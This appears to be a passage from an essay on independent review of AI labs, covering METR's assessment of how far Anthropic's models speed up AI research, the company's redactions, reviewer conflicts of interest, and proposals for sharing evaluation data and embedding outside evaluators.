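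The redacted evidence is probably not all more dramatic than the published part. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A different reviewer might have settled on 1.5x from the same data. The best check would be for Anthropic to show the full report to a second group with no stake in METR's conclusion. thezvi suggests that Congress ask to see it, using a subpoena if necessary.

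A reviewer's terms matter as much as its access. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's May review, but it didn't use that right or redact anything. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. By November, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, which was an improvement, though Anthropic had become much more willing to redact.

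METR takes no payment for this work and depends on donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will probably be common, because few people understand AI research well enough to review it and the laboratories want to hire many of them.

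Toner and colleagues have proposed indicators for tracking the automation of AI research, but outsiders can follow most of them only if companies release the data. METR's experience suggests which data would be most valuable. With scores for newer unreleased models, METR got 1.9x, compared with 1.7x in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card, and it used records of training compute to reject an obvious explanation. Raw survey answers would also help, since the problem with the fifth respondent was discovered only through correspondence. A company could regularly give reviewers all of this data in the same format and publish at least the ratios that don't reveal how it trains its models.

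Anthropic has pledged to go further by embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. McCandlish says this plan is separate from METR's assessment, which Anthropic began arranging earlier in the year. Permanent evaluators could shorten the delay before outsiders learn about a change in the pace of progress. Model 2 finished training in July, but the public did not learn until November what it implied about that pace. By then, Anthropic had trained two more models. Evaluators who see the scores as they come in could raise a concern within days, if their agreements allow them to publish it.
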